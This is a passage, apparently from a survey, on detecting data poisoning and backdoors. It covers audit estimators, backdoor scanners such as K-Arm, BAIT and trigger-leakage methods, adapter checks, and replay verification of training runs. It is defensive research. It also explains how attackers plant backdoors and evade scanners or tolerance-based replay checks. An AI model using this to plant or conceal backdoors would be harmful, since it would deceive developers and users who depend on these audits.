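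Greedy selection did surprisingly well on revenue. Henderson and colleagues think it explored by accident, because its predictions were noisy and the returns changed from year to year. They caution that it might explore too little in a larger population. The UCB rule chose more high-income taxpayers than the greedy rule but raised no more money from them. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, and the rule did not distinguish between trees that disagreed for lack of data and trees that disagreed because the returns were hard to predict. An auditor of training data could make the same mistake by repeatedly choosing a forum full of strange text, where predictions stay uncertain however many documents the auditor reads.

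### Combining an LLM judge with human audits

In the tax study, every audit had a reward, but there was no cheap second opinion. Ao and colleagues studied a developer who can get one from an LLM judge while trying to find the best of several options, such as chatbots. The judge scores every sample, and the developer sees each score before deciding whether to pay for a human audit, which costs 20 times as much.

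The paper first proves that the judge's scores alone can't reliably identify the better of two options, however many samples the judge scores. The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, the judge gives each option a score of 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The true average quality is 0.6 for option A and 0.4 for option B in the first world, and the reverse in the second. Because the scores look the same in both worlds, a rule based on them picks A with the same probability x in each. The rule is therefore wrong with probability 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, and one of these must be at least a half.

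A judge might flag 2% of the documents from each of two vendors, even though one vendor's flagged documents are poisoned and the other's are clumsy translations. Running the same judge on a million more documents would measure the flag rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show which vendor's documents are poisoned.

Auditing the most suspicious samples and averaging the results does not solve the problem either, because those samples are not typical of the rest. Ao and colleagues instead start from the judge's average score and use weighted audits to correct it:

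$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_i+\frac{A_i}{q_i}\,(Y_i-F_i)\right]$$

F_i is the judge's score for sample i, Y_i is the human verdict, A_i is 1 if the sample was audited and 0 otherwise, and q_i is the probability of an audit. Every q_i must stay above some minimum, and the developer must log it at the time. The choice of audits may depend on anything already on record, including the score, but not on the unseen verdict. An auditor who skims a document and records the audit only when something looks wrong breaks this last condition.

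In the running example, suppose again that the judge flags 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of honest ones, and that human checks never err. The auditor reads each flagged document with probability 10% and each unflagged one with probability 0.1%, for about 2,000 checks in all. The judge flags 10,222 documents. About 1,000 of the flagged documents the auditor reads are honest, and each subtracts ten from that count. Each unflagged document the auditor finds to be poisoned adds 1,000, but this happens in only about one audit in 40. The average result is 10,222 − 9,997 + 25 = 250, which is the true number of poisoned documents.

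The standard error is about 340 documents, barely below the roughly 350 from 2,000 random checks, because the formula treats each flag as a score of 1 although only 2.2% of flagged documents are poisoned. If the developer replaces each flag's score with 0.022, the standard error falls to about 160. The judge then helps almost entirely by guiding which documents the auditor checks. Those checks find about 22 poisoned documents on average, compared with about 0.5 for random checks.

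*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with deliberately bad judges. One trial raised all the judges' scores, another increased the correlation between their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and a third made them all fail together on 8% of the items. The method's error guarantee held in every trial because it depends on the random audits, so a bad judge only increases the number of audits the developer needs.

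To save on audits, Ao and colleagues make the audit probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar samples:

$$q(x,F)\propto\sqrt{E\left[(Y-F)^2\mid x,F\right]}$$

Here x is what the developer knows about the sample, such as its language or topic. The algorithm repeatedly compares the current leader with its strongest rival, and stops when the leader's confidence interval lies entirely above all the others. The intervals are anytime-valid, so they remain valid even if the algorithm stops early.

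In a simulation with four options of true quality 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, auditing in proportion to the judge's error cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with auditing a flat 10% of samples. It came within about 20% of what was achievable with perfect knowledge of the errors. In another comparison, auditing everything cost 10,500 units, auditing a flat 10% cost 1,603, and a simpler adaptive rule cost 1,442. Most of that saving therefore came from using a judge with any random audits at all.

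Ao and colleagues also report that the judge alone was right 0% of the time, and they attribute this to the judge's bias. But the bias in these simulations was the same for all four options, so it could not have changed their ranking. More likely, the procedure could never narrow its intervals enough to name a winner without audits.

The extended version, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds tests with real language models and allows human verdicts to arrive late, as is normal in vendor audits. On customer support tickets, the algorithm chose the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. That record is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%.

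### From tax returns and chatbots to training data

The same weighting applies here without change because it depends only on the auditor's random choices. The tax study's main practical result also applies, so a developer can keep some randomness in how it chooses audits and still get nearly all the benefit of targeting.

The low base rate is the biggest obstacle to applying the rest. Nearly half of the random tax audits led to a correction of $200 or more, so even a small random sample gave the model many examples to learn from. If the developer in the running example audited 60 contributors at random, the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of including even one culprit. The random forest learned from hundreds of corrected returns, but a developer may have no confirmed cases of poisoning. The developer would then have to rely on planted examples or on scores, like Telltale's,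 that don't require confirmed cases.

Contributors also don't file a standard form as taxpayers do, and the value of catching one is harder to define. A larger tax correction is worth more than a smaller one, but catching the fourth malicious contributor may be worth more than catching the first if it brings the number of poisoned documents below the number needed to create a backdoor. A bandit rule that counts each find equally would not account for this.

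The stopping rule for judges and audits fails for a different reason. With 1,000 contributors, 1,000 documents each and a minimum audit probability of 10%, Ao and colleagues' general formula for the confidence interval gives a margin of at least 11 percentage points on either side from the audits alone. Malicious and honest contributors in the running example differ by only five points, so the algorithm would never stop. The formula is better suited to comparing four chatbots that differ by ten points and can produce as many samples as the budget allows. To show that a particular contributor is malicious, the developer would do better to use the score to choose suspects and then apply a sequential test to each.

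Finally, Henderson and colleagues did not consider how audits affect tax evasion. They used old tax returns, which could not change in response to the selection rule, but an attacker who knows how a score works can write documents that score low.

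## Dividing scans among the parts of a trained model

All the methods described so far require access to the contributors or to what they submitted. A company that downloads a finished model from a public repository has neither, and a vendor that trains a model for a client may keep the data. In both cases, the auditor has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

A backdoor scanner searches a model for a hidden trigger. It has many candidates to check, such as the output classes of an image classifier, pairs of classes, layers, or add-on adapters. Searching each candidate takes a lot of computation, and at most a few are compromised. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats the candidates as the arms of a bandit problem and gives most of the computing time to those whose searches are making progress.

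### How a scanner searches for a trigger

The typical backdoor in an image classifier is a small patch that makes the model assign a target class to any image carrying it. A scanner that doesn't know the patch can try to construct one. For a suspected target class t, it takes a few clean images and looks for a pattern P and a mask M, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It turns each image x into

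$$\hat x=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot P$$

and adjusts P and M to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(t,F(\hat x))+\alpha\,\|M\|_1$$

The first term is the loss of the model F on class t, which falls as the model puts more of the altered images in that class. The second is the size of the trigger, weighted by α. Covering enough of an image can push it into any class, so a successful trigger indicates a backdoor only if it is unusually small.

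Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, runs this search once for each class and flags the model if one trigger is exceptionally small. But a trigger may work only on images of one class, for example by making the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Every ordered pair of classes is then a candidate. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has 1,000 classes and so 999,000 such pairs.

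A scan can miss a backdoor if it searches briefly for a trigger for every class and then continues only with the classes that have the smallest triggers. Shen and colleagues show this in a model with 14 classes. After ten steps, the scan kept five classes and dropped the backdoor's target class because its trigger was still large.

### K-Arm optimization step by step

K-Arm keeps every class on its list in play:

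1. Make one arm for each class and one for each ordered pair, which gives N² arms.
2. Optionally, shorten the list with a cheap pre-screen.
3. Warm up by giving each remaining arm two rounds of search. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the clean images, or when it has failed for ten passes through them.
4. Give the next round to the arm with the highest score 70% of the time, and to a random arm otherwise.
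5. Repeat step 4 until some trigger is small enough to count as a backdoor or time runs out.

The score of an arm rewards both fast progress and a small trigger:

$$A=\frac{\|M_1\|_1-\|M\|_1}{\text{time spent}}+\frac{\beta}{\|M\|_1}$$

M₁ is the mask of the first trigger that worked, M is the current one, and β is 100,000. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which must be a slip, since it would penalise progress.)

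Suppose 20 seconds of search have shrunk the trigger for class A from 2,000 to 1,000 and the trigger for class B from 900 to 800. A scores 50 + 100 = 150 and B scores 5 + 125 = 130, so A gets the next round even though its trigger is larger. If another 20 seconds of search don't shrink A's trigger, A's score drops to 125 and B gets the next round. Triggers for clean classes often shrink quickly at first and then stall, which gives a backdoored class that starts slowly time to overtake them.

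The random rounds help much less on a long list. They reach a particular arm about once every 67 rounds when there are 20 arms, but only about once every 3,300 rounds when there are 1,000.

Shen and colleagues also had to account for patterns that behave like triggers but were not planted. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto a cat may be enough to make a model classify the cat as a dog. Such confusions usually work in both directions, whereas a planted trigger works in only one. An improved version of the method therefore also searches from the target class back to the victim class and compares the two scores.

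### Where the savings came from

Most of the test models, 3,231 in total, came from the first four rounds of TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Shen and colleagues also scanned 14 ImageNet models, half of which had a backdoor that works on every class. Accuracy in the table is the share of models that a scanner correctly classified as backdoored or clean.

| Method | TrojAI rounds 2–4, accuracy | Time per model | ImageNet, accuracy | Time per model |
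|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class in full (Neural Cleanse) | 57% | 9 hours | 71% | 61 hours |
| Early cut to the smallest triggers | 55% | 58 minutes | 64% | 12 hours |
| K-Arm | 79% | 30 minutes | 88% | 5.3 hours |
| K-Arm with pre-screen | 78% | 2.3 minutes | 100% | 3.7 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screen, both directions | 89% | 4.6 minutes | – | – |

In the competition itself, on hidden test models, K-Arm came first in two of the four rounds and second in the other two.

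On ImageNet, the bandit rule made the scan about 12 times faster, and the pre-screen then made it another 85 times faster, largely by shortening the warm-up. With K arms, the scan takes

$$2K+S$$

rounds, where S is the number of rounds after the warm-up, and the bandit rule has no influence on the first term. A thousand arms use 2,000 rounds before the rule makes its first choice, while 20 arms use only 40. If S were 100, the warm-up would be 95% of the work on the long list. Sequential searches for a malicious contributor have a similar minimum cost.

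The full search was less accurate despite taking far longer, because the extra searching produces false flags. A scanner that searches a clean class for long enough tends to find a small natural pattern that passes for a trigger.

A longer warm-up would not replace the bandit rule. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each round, the backdoor's target class had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of models after the warm-up. That share eventually rose to about 90%, but different sets of models needed different numbers of rounds, and running 20 rounds for every arm would have taken too much computation. In the remaining 10%, the target class never stood out.

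### How a pre-screen can discard the guilty class

The pre-screen needs no search. An attacker who wants a backdoor that works on every class usually trains the model on patched images of many kinds, all labelled with the target class. The model also learns to associate the ordinary content of those images with the target class, so it scores that class fairly high even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a class if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. For pairs of victim and target classes, the threshold is 90% of the victim class's images. On ImageNet, this cut the list from 1,000 classes to 20.

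A discarded class is never searched, so no later step can correct the mistake. Shen and colleagues tested this with ten small image classifiers trained to keep the target class's score low on clean images. A mild version of this training lowered the model's accuracy by two points, and K-Arm still detected every backdoor. A stronger version reduced detection to 70% but cut accuracy from 80% to 71%. At the next strength, detection was 40% and accuracy 66%. Evading detection therefore required a large loss of accuracy, though a buyer who doesn't know how accurate the model should be might not notice it.

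This is the same problem as with the unlisted contributors. An auditor who scans many models could search a few randomly chosen discarded classes in each and gradually learn how often the pre-screen is wrong.

In 2021, scanners could check a thousand classes in minutes if the trigger was small and the auditor had a few clean images per class.

### Language models have no list of classes

In a language model, the trigger and the target output can each be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets, too many to give each its own arm.

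K-Arm also relies on the trigger shrinking as the search gets closer, but a search for a phrase gives no such steady sign of progress. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing search methods on a poisoned language model. Each time, the loss swung up and down and ended around 4.5, while the true trigger and target would have given 0.1.

BAIT therefore looks for the target and ignores the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns the order of its words, so given the first token, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token predictions. If the predictions are widely spread, BAIT drops that token. If one continuation is clearly ahead, BAIT follows it. In intermediate cases, it tries the top five continuations and looks one token further.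 In one poisoned model, "are" was more likely than "have" after "We", but "We have" was followed by "kidnapped" with 99% probability, which exposed the attacker's sentence. BAIT flags a model if the average probability along some sequence exceeds 0.9.

On 122 openly available models, BAIT ranked a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time, compared with 61% for older methods. As with K-Arm's warm-up, scan time depends on the length of the list being searched, which here is the model's vocabulary. Scans of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models took 290 seconds with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 1,013 seconds with 128,000 and 2,395 seconds with 256,000.

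BAIT works only if the backdoor produces roughly the same text each time. But *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor in which a short phrase makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, so the output changes with every question.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to build a short list of triggers. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the fact that models often memorise poisoned examples:

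1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings. Many of them reproduce training examples.
2. Extract the strings that keep recurring.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from its usual answer.
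4. Test the ten best strings on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and five of six that wrote insecure code. It often needed only part of the trigger, since many backdoors respond to fragments. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still pass that test one time in twenty. When it missed a fixed-output backdoor, the true trigger had either failed to emerge as a recurring string or not reached the top ten, a weakness it shares with K-Arm's pre-screen.

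Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

If somebody still has the training data, recovering the trigger is much more useful than learning only whether the model has a backdoor. In the running example, a text search for the trigger phrase would find all 250 poisoned documents and so identify the five contributors. However, the scanner probably could not recover the phrase, because a model is far less likely to leak text that appeared so rarely in its training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the fixed-output experiments were poisoned, compared with 0.025% of the data in the running example.

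Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and is looking for what prompts it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

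### Whether language-model scanners adapt

None of these scanners shifts computation between candidates as K-Arm does. BAIT drops unpromising tokens early, so it resembles a series of sequential tests, but it never compares two starting tokens to decide which should get more computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues generate 510 texts and test ten strings regardless of the early results. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) sets the number of candidate triggers according to how much computation the auditor has available.

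Adapting each query to earlier responses helps only if a failed attempt shows where to look next. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, proved this for image classifiers with a known target class. Their scanner is given a list of possible models, each with its own trigger, and observes which class the actual model returns for each trigger it tries. They constructed two sets of 48 possible models in which every trigger is equally successful and every query returns each class equally often. Finding the trigger takes at most five queries in the first set and 15 in the second. Each wrong class returned rules out about half of the main group of possibilities in the first set, but may rule out only one in the second. If the scanner can observe only whether the model returned the target class, both sets can take 47 queries, and adapting saves nothing.

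The language-model scanners produce graded scores, which a bandit rule could use. It could score every recurring string on a single prompt, drop the worst-scoring half, and use the saved computation on the rest. But a weak early score could eliminate the true trigger, as it did in the 14-class model.

### Choosing which adapters to scan

The budget is easier to divide when the auditor has many adapters and must decide which to scan. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute 20 statistics from an adapter's weights without running the model. A simple classifier trained on known clean and poisoned adapters labelled every test adapter correctly in three model families, but a different kind of attack might not leave the same marks in the weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* recommends checking the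 weights in a similar way first, then running behavioural tests on the flagged adapters to find out what they respond to. The weight check is impossible once somebody has merged the adapter into the base model.

Obidov (2026), in *LoRAScan*, instead monitors the adapter while it is in use. About 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model show sharp spikes when a trigger arrives. Monitoring for these spikes can block a triggered request, but it can't show in advance that an adapter is safe.

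Suppose each of the 1,000 contributors in the running example supplies an adapter instead of documents, and five of the adapters are poisoned. Scanning all of them at BAIT's slowest speed above would take 28 days of computing time. If a weight check flags 95% of poisoned adapters and 5% of honest ones, about 55 remain, and scanning those takes 36 hours. A scanner that catches 90% of the poisoned adapters it scans would then find 4.3 of the five on average. If it also wrongly flags 2% of honest adapters, it would flag about one honest contributor, compared with about 20 if it scanned all 1,000 adapters. These estimates assume the two checks err independently.

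## Recomputing randomly chosen parts of a training run

Besides scanning a finished model for traces of an attack, an auditor can check the training itself by repeating parts of it and comparing the results, if the trainer has kept good records. This is useful when the suspect is whoever ran the computation, such as when a developer spreads a training run over other people's machines, a client pays a company to train a model, or a government wants to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement on AI.

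### Why the trainer must commit before the draw

Training is a long chain of small updates. An auditor who knows the model's weights at one point, the documents that came next and the random seeds (the numbers that fix every "random" choice in the program) can calculate what the weights should be a little later. A replay audit uses this in four steps:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies, or checkpoints, divide the run into segments.
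2. The trainer sends the auditor a hash of the data, the seeds and every checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one.
3. The auditor draws some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the trainer hands over the data and the checkpoints at both ends. The auditor confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

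Suppose the trainer has falsified 50 of 1,000 segments. By the same arithmetic as for random document checks, replaying 59 segments chosen at random has just over a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment. This takes about 6% of the whole run's computation.

All of that depends on the order of steps 2 and 3. A trainer who knew the draw before sending the hashes could compute those 59 segments honestly and falsify any of the others without being caught. The trainer must also be unable to predict or influence the draw.

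If honest replays always match exactly, a single mismatch is enough to prove cheating, however rare cheating is. Replays would then avoid the many false flags that document checks produce.

### Volunteers who check one another

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for groups of participants, called peers, who train a model together over the internet without a trusted server. In each step, every peer calculates a gradient on its own small batch of data, and the group combines the gradients into one update. A single peer who sends a wrong gradient can ruin the result, but the protocol tolerates malicious peers who collude and know nearly everything about the system, provided they make up less than half of the group.

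Every peer has the full training data, and a public seed determines each peer's batch, so any peer can recompute any other's gradient. A step goes roughly as follows:

1. Each peer calculates its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are peers, and broadcasts a hash of each part.
2. Each peer collects one part from everybody and combines the versions with a rule that limits the pull of outliers. It broadcasts a hash of the result before sending it out.
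3. The peers jointly generate a random number that no malicious peer can predict or influence.
4. That number selects m validators and a peer for each of them to check. In the next step, the validators recompute those peers' gradients instead of calculating their own.
5. A validator who finds a discrepancy accuses the peer. Everybody else then recomputes the gradient and compares it with the hashes from step 1. If the gradient was wrong, the group bans the accused, and if it was right, the group bans the accuser.

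The last rule discourages false accusations. Some misconduct, such as failing to send data on time, leaves no proof, so a peer may also have another peer removed if it leaves too. At least one of the two is always malicious. If seven of 16 peers are malicious, one such removal lowers their share from 43.8% to 42.9% or less.

The draw in step 4 picks a particular peer with probability m/n, where n is the number of peers, and misses it with probability 1 − m/n. The draws are independent, so a peer who cheats in every one of T rounds escapes them all with probability

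$$P(\text{escape})=\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{T}$$

Suppose the 1,000 contributors in the running example supply computation instead of documents. Training lasts 1,000 rounds, and the developer checks two contributors per round, for the same total of 2,000 checks. A contributor who cheats in every round escapes detection with probability 0.998^1,000, or 13.5%. If all five culprits do this, the chance that they all escape is about one in 22,000. A contributor who cheats in only 50 rounds escapes about 90% of the time, as did the contributor who hid 50 poisoned documents among 1,000 and had two documents checked.

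The formula assumes that validators are honest. In the experiments of Gorbunov and colleagues, malicious validators never accused anybody. With seven malicious peers out of 16 and one validator per round, a given cheater has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked each round, and the validator checking it has a 9 in 15 chance of being honest. The cheater's chance of being exposed in a round is then 3.75%, compared with 6.25% if all validators were honest, and its chance of going unexposed for 50 rounds is 15% instead of 4%.

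Random checks cannot prevent the damage an attacker does before the first check. The combining rule in step 2 reduces this damage by limiting how far anyone can push a single update. With that rule alone, an attacker could still push a little in every step forever. The convergence proof therefore depends on both the checks, which limit how many times attackers can deviate on average, and the rule, which limits the size of each deviation.

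In the main experiment, 16 peers trained an image classifier. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the group banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. With the stricter of two settings for the combining rule, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from all but one attack. The exception was an attack in which the peers coordinated small distortions that stayed within the normal variation between gradients. Recovering from it required two validators per step, or an eighth of the group's computation. Without any attack, the protocol lowered final accuracy by at most 0.6%. Results were similar when 16 machines trained ALBERT-large, a language model, but the researchers left out the coordinated attack because it was hard to run efficiently on real machines.

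These attacks all tried to wreck the model. Recomputation would expose a gradient that carries a backdoor just as surely, but an attacker planting a backdoor may not need many rounds. Each machine in the ALBERT experiment processed 256 examples per step, so a malicious one could fit 250 poisoned examples into a single step. With one validator, the chance of that machine being checked on that step would be only 1 in 16. The experiments don't show whether such a short attack, weakened by the combining rule, would leave a lasting backdoor.

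The alternative is to check every task. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a method that gives each gradient task to several workers and has a trusted server compare their answers. One version identified all the attackers within about five steps when the attackers were a random selection of workers with little ability to collude. But having three workers do each task triples the computation, compared with an eighth for two random validators.

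### When random checks come too late

Large models often don't fit on one volunteer's machine, so in pipeline-parallel training each worker holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the worker with the next ones. There are no comparable gradients to combine, so nothing limits the effect of a bad output. An error from an early layer can also grow as it passes through later layers, until an honest worker further along looks guilty.

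Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, argue that random recomputation fails here because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps. Their system puts trusted verifier machines between the stages. These don't recompute anything, which keeps them cheap enough to run without graphics processors (GPUs). Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it:

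$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here h̄_t is the average output of all workers at that stage in step t, and β sets how slowly the average adapts. The verifier measures each worker's distance from the average in four ways and flags the worker if any distance is unusual compared with recent honest ones. It collects the first honest values during a warm-up with trusted workers only. When it flags a worker, it signals verifiers at later stages to ignore anomalies in the same batch, so that they don't flag the wrong worker.

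The system immediately bans a worker for an extreme deviation. A milder deviation adds a point, five points lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row remove a point. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest keeping the false-flag rate below 1%, but it should probably be well below that. If an honest worker were flagged independently in 1% of steps, it would have only a 37% chance of completing the next 100 steps without a flag. Its points would accumulate faster than they expired, and the system would eventually ban it. At 0.5%, a point would tend to expire before the worker received another.

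The system trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught the most damaging attacks most reliably but sometimes missed weak ones. That trade-off is sensible if the concern is sabotage, but less reassuring if it is backdoors, because an attacker planting a backdoor has good reason to leave the model's general performance intact.

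### A company that has to prove what it trained on

Peers can check one another because they share the data and the work, but a regulator who asks a single company what it trained a model on has only the company's own records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that establishes what a model was trained on. In the paper's own procedure, the company hands over a transcript with the documents, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The paper assumes the company will lie only if it expects to get away with it.

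Replaying the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues therefore use tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment, and replay only the segments that look suspicious.

A dishonest company might invent a transcript that happens to end at the right weights. It could, for example, craft fake documents that push the weights wherever it wants them to go. To prevent this, the company has to calculate its random seed from the data:

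$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

H is the hash function, d₁ to d_a are the documents, and ∘ joins the hashes into one string. The company may choose s_rand, a small number, so that it can repeat a run with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single letter in one document reshuffles all of them, so the company can't tailor a document to a particular moment in training.

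The next test uses a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. For a short time, a model predicts the documents it has just seen better than other documents. They measure this memorisation, for a document d and a checkpoint W, as

$$M(d,W)=E_{v}\left[L(v,W)\right]-L(d,W)$$

where L is the loss and v runs over held-out documents that the company did not train on. On average, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model has seen d, and then fades. An invented checkpoint lacks this peak, and the auditor can notice its absence by testing 1% of the documents.

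The same measure reveals documents that the company declared but never used. The test looks at how much M jumps for each document from one checkpoint to the next, and sets a threshold that 10% of held-out documents fall below. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of a segment's declared documents do, the company can have skipped at most about 20% of them, because a tenth of that 20% would already account for the whole 2%.

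| False claim | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Two different runs presented as one | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier documents |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in memorisation |
| Declared documents that the company skipped | Too many documents with small jumps in memorisation |
| Undeclared documents that the company added | Weights that moved further than they should have |

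These tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the training run, not counting replays. The main experiments split the training of a 124-million-parameter model into 18 segments, so replaying one segment would add nearly 6%.

Undeclared documents are the hardest to detect, because an auditor can't test the model's memory of a text nobody has shown them. The we​ight changes stood out when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more as computer code. A segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is around 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contained less than a fiftieth as many tokens.

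Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes made directly to the weights. A company might also hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while, or by combining several tricks that would each fail alone. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training starts and so can't determine the seed.

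Replay could close part of this gap, since even one undeclared document changes the weights slightly. If the company hid its poison in one of 18 segments, replaying that segment would expose it, provided nothing else could explain the difference in weights.

### Honest replays that do not match

Rounding can usually explain a mismatch between the recomputed result and the original. Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of the steps matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last digits. A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of small processors, and different models of GPU split it differently. The resulting differences grow over a long run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU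 with the same software, data order and seed. The three trained models had different weights, and their accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

An auditor with different hardware therefore has to accept a result that is merely close. The usual measure, which Choi and colleagues also use, is the mismatch relative to the distance the weights moved during the segment:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\right)}<\varepsilon$$

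W_{i−1} and W_i are the reported checkpoints, Ŵ_i is the auditor's own result, and ε is the tolerance. A strict tolerance causes false flags, which exact replay avoided. If an honest segment fails 1% of the time, an auditor who replays 59 segments has a 45% chance of wrongly flagging an honest trainer.

A generous tolerance gives a dishonest trainer room to move the weights. Each replay starts from the checkpoint that the trainer reported, so the auditor never sees the deviations add up. If ε is 2% of a segment's movement, a trainer who used the full tolerance in the same direction in each of 18 similar-sized segments could shift the weights by up to 36% of one segment's movement, and every segment would pass. Later training might undo some of this shift. Still, Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers forged records under tolerance-based checks, and Choi and colleagues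 admit that they would miss some backdoors, including those planted through small changes to the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits, which erases most differences between GPUs. Occasionally two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 0.4999 and 0.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. So the trainer also logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds those values the same way. With this method, all pairings of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both when training the image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model.

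Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, and each step had only 512 tokens. At that rate, the run of 8.8 billion tokens in the experiments of Choi and colleagues would need about 340 terabytes. The auditor would use almost none of this data, since it had to correct only around 20 values per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. A trainer who can repeat its computation exactly on its own GPUs might avoid storing the full log by recreating it only for segments that the auditor selects.

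The log also lets a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use choose the rounding direction in the few doubtful cases and pick the resulting model they like best. The trainer would still have to use the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a backdoor of their choice this way, though they leave the question open.

Once honest results agree exactly, a client can also skip routine audits and call in an auditor only when the model behaves suspiciously. This approach is called optimistic because the client presumes the trainer is honest until someone objects. The auditor repeats the entire run, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it. If the top hashes differ, they compare the next level down and follow the first branch that differs, repeating this until they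 reach the first segment on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then has to recompute only that segment to decide who is wrong. This gives much stronger assurance than a random sample, but the auditor needs the resources to repeat the whole run.

### Checks between states

Rival governments can't share a transcript, because the weights, the code and the customers' data are the very secrets they want to protect. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, proposes a way to audit random samples without revealing them:

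1. Simple devices on the cables of a data centre compute hashes of all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI machines. Only the hashes go to the other government.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it, together with a record of what the machines were doing.
3. Later, the other government picks hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
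4. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, repeat the computation and check whether it complied with the agreement.
5. If the computers agree, the room releases a minimal answer, such as the hashes of any records that broke the rules.

The commitment has to come first for the same reason as before. It also lets the inspectors recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheats would have to anticipate future checks. Where a government needs fast but untrusted hardware for the replay, a small trusted computer gives that hardware the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so the hardware can't copy it.

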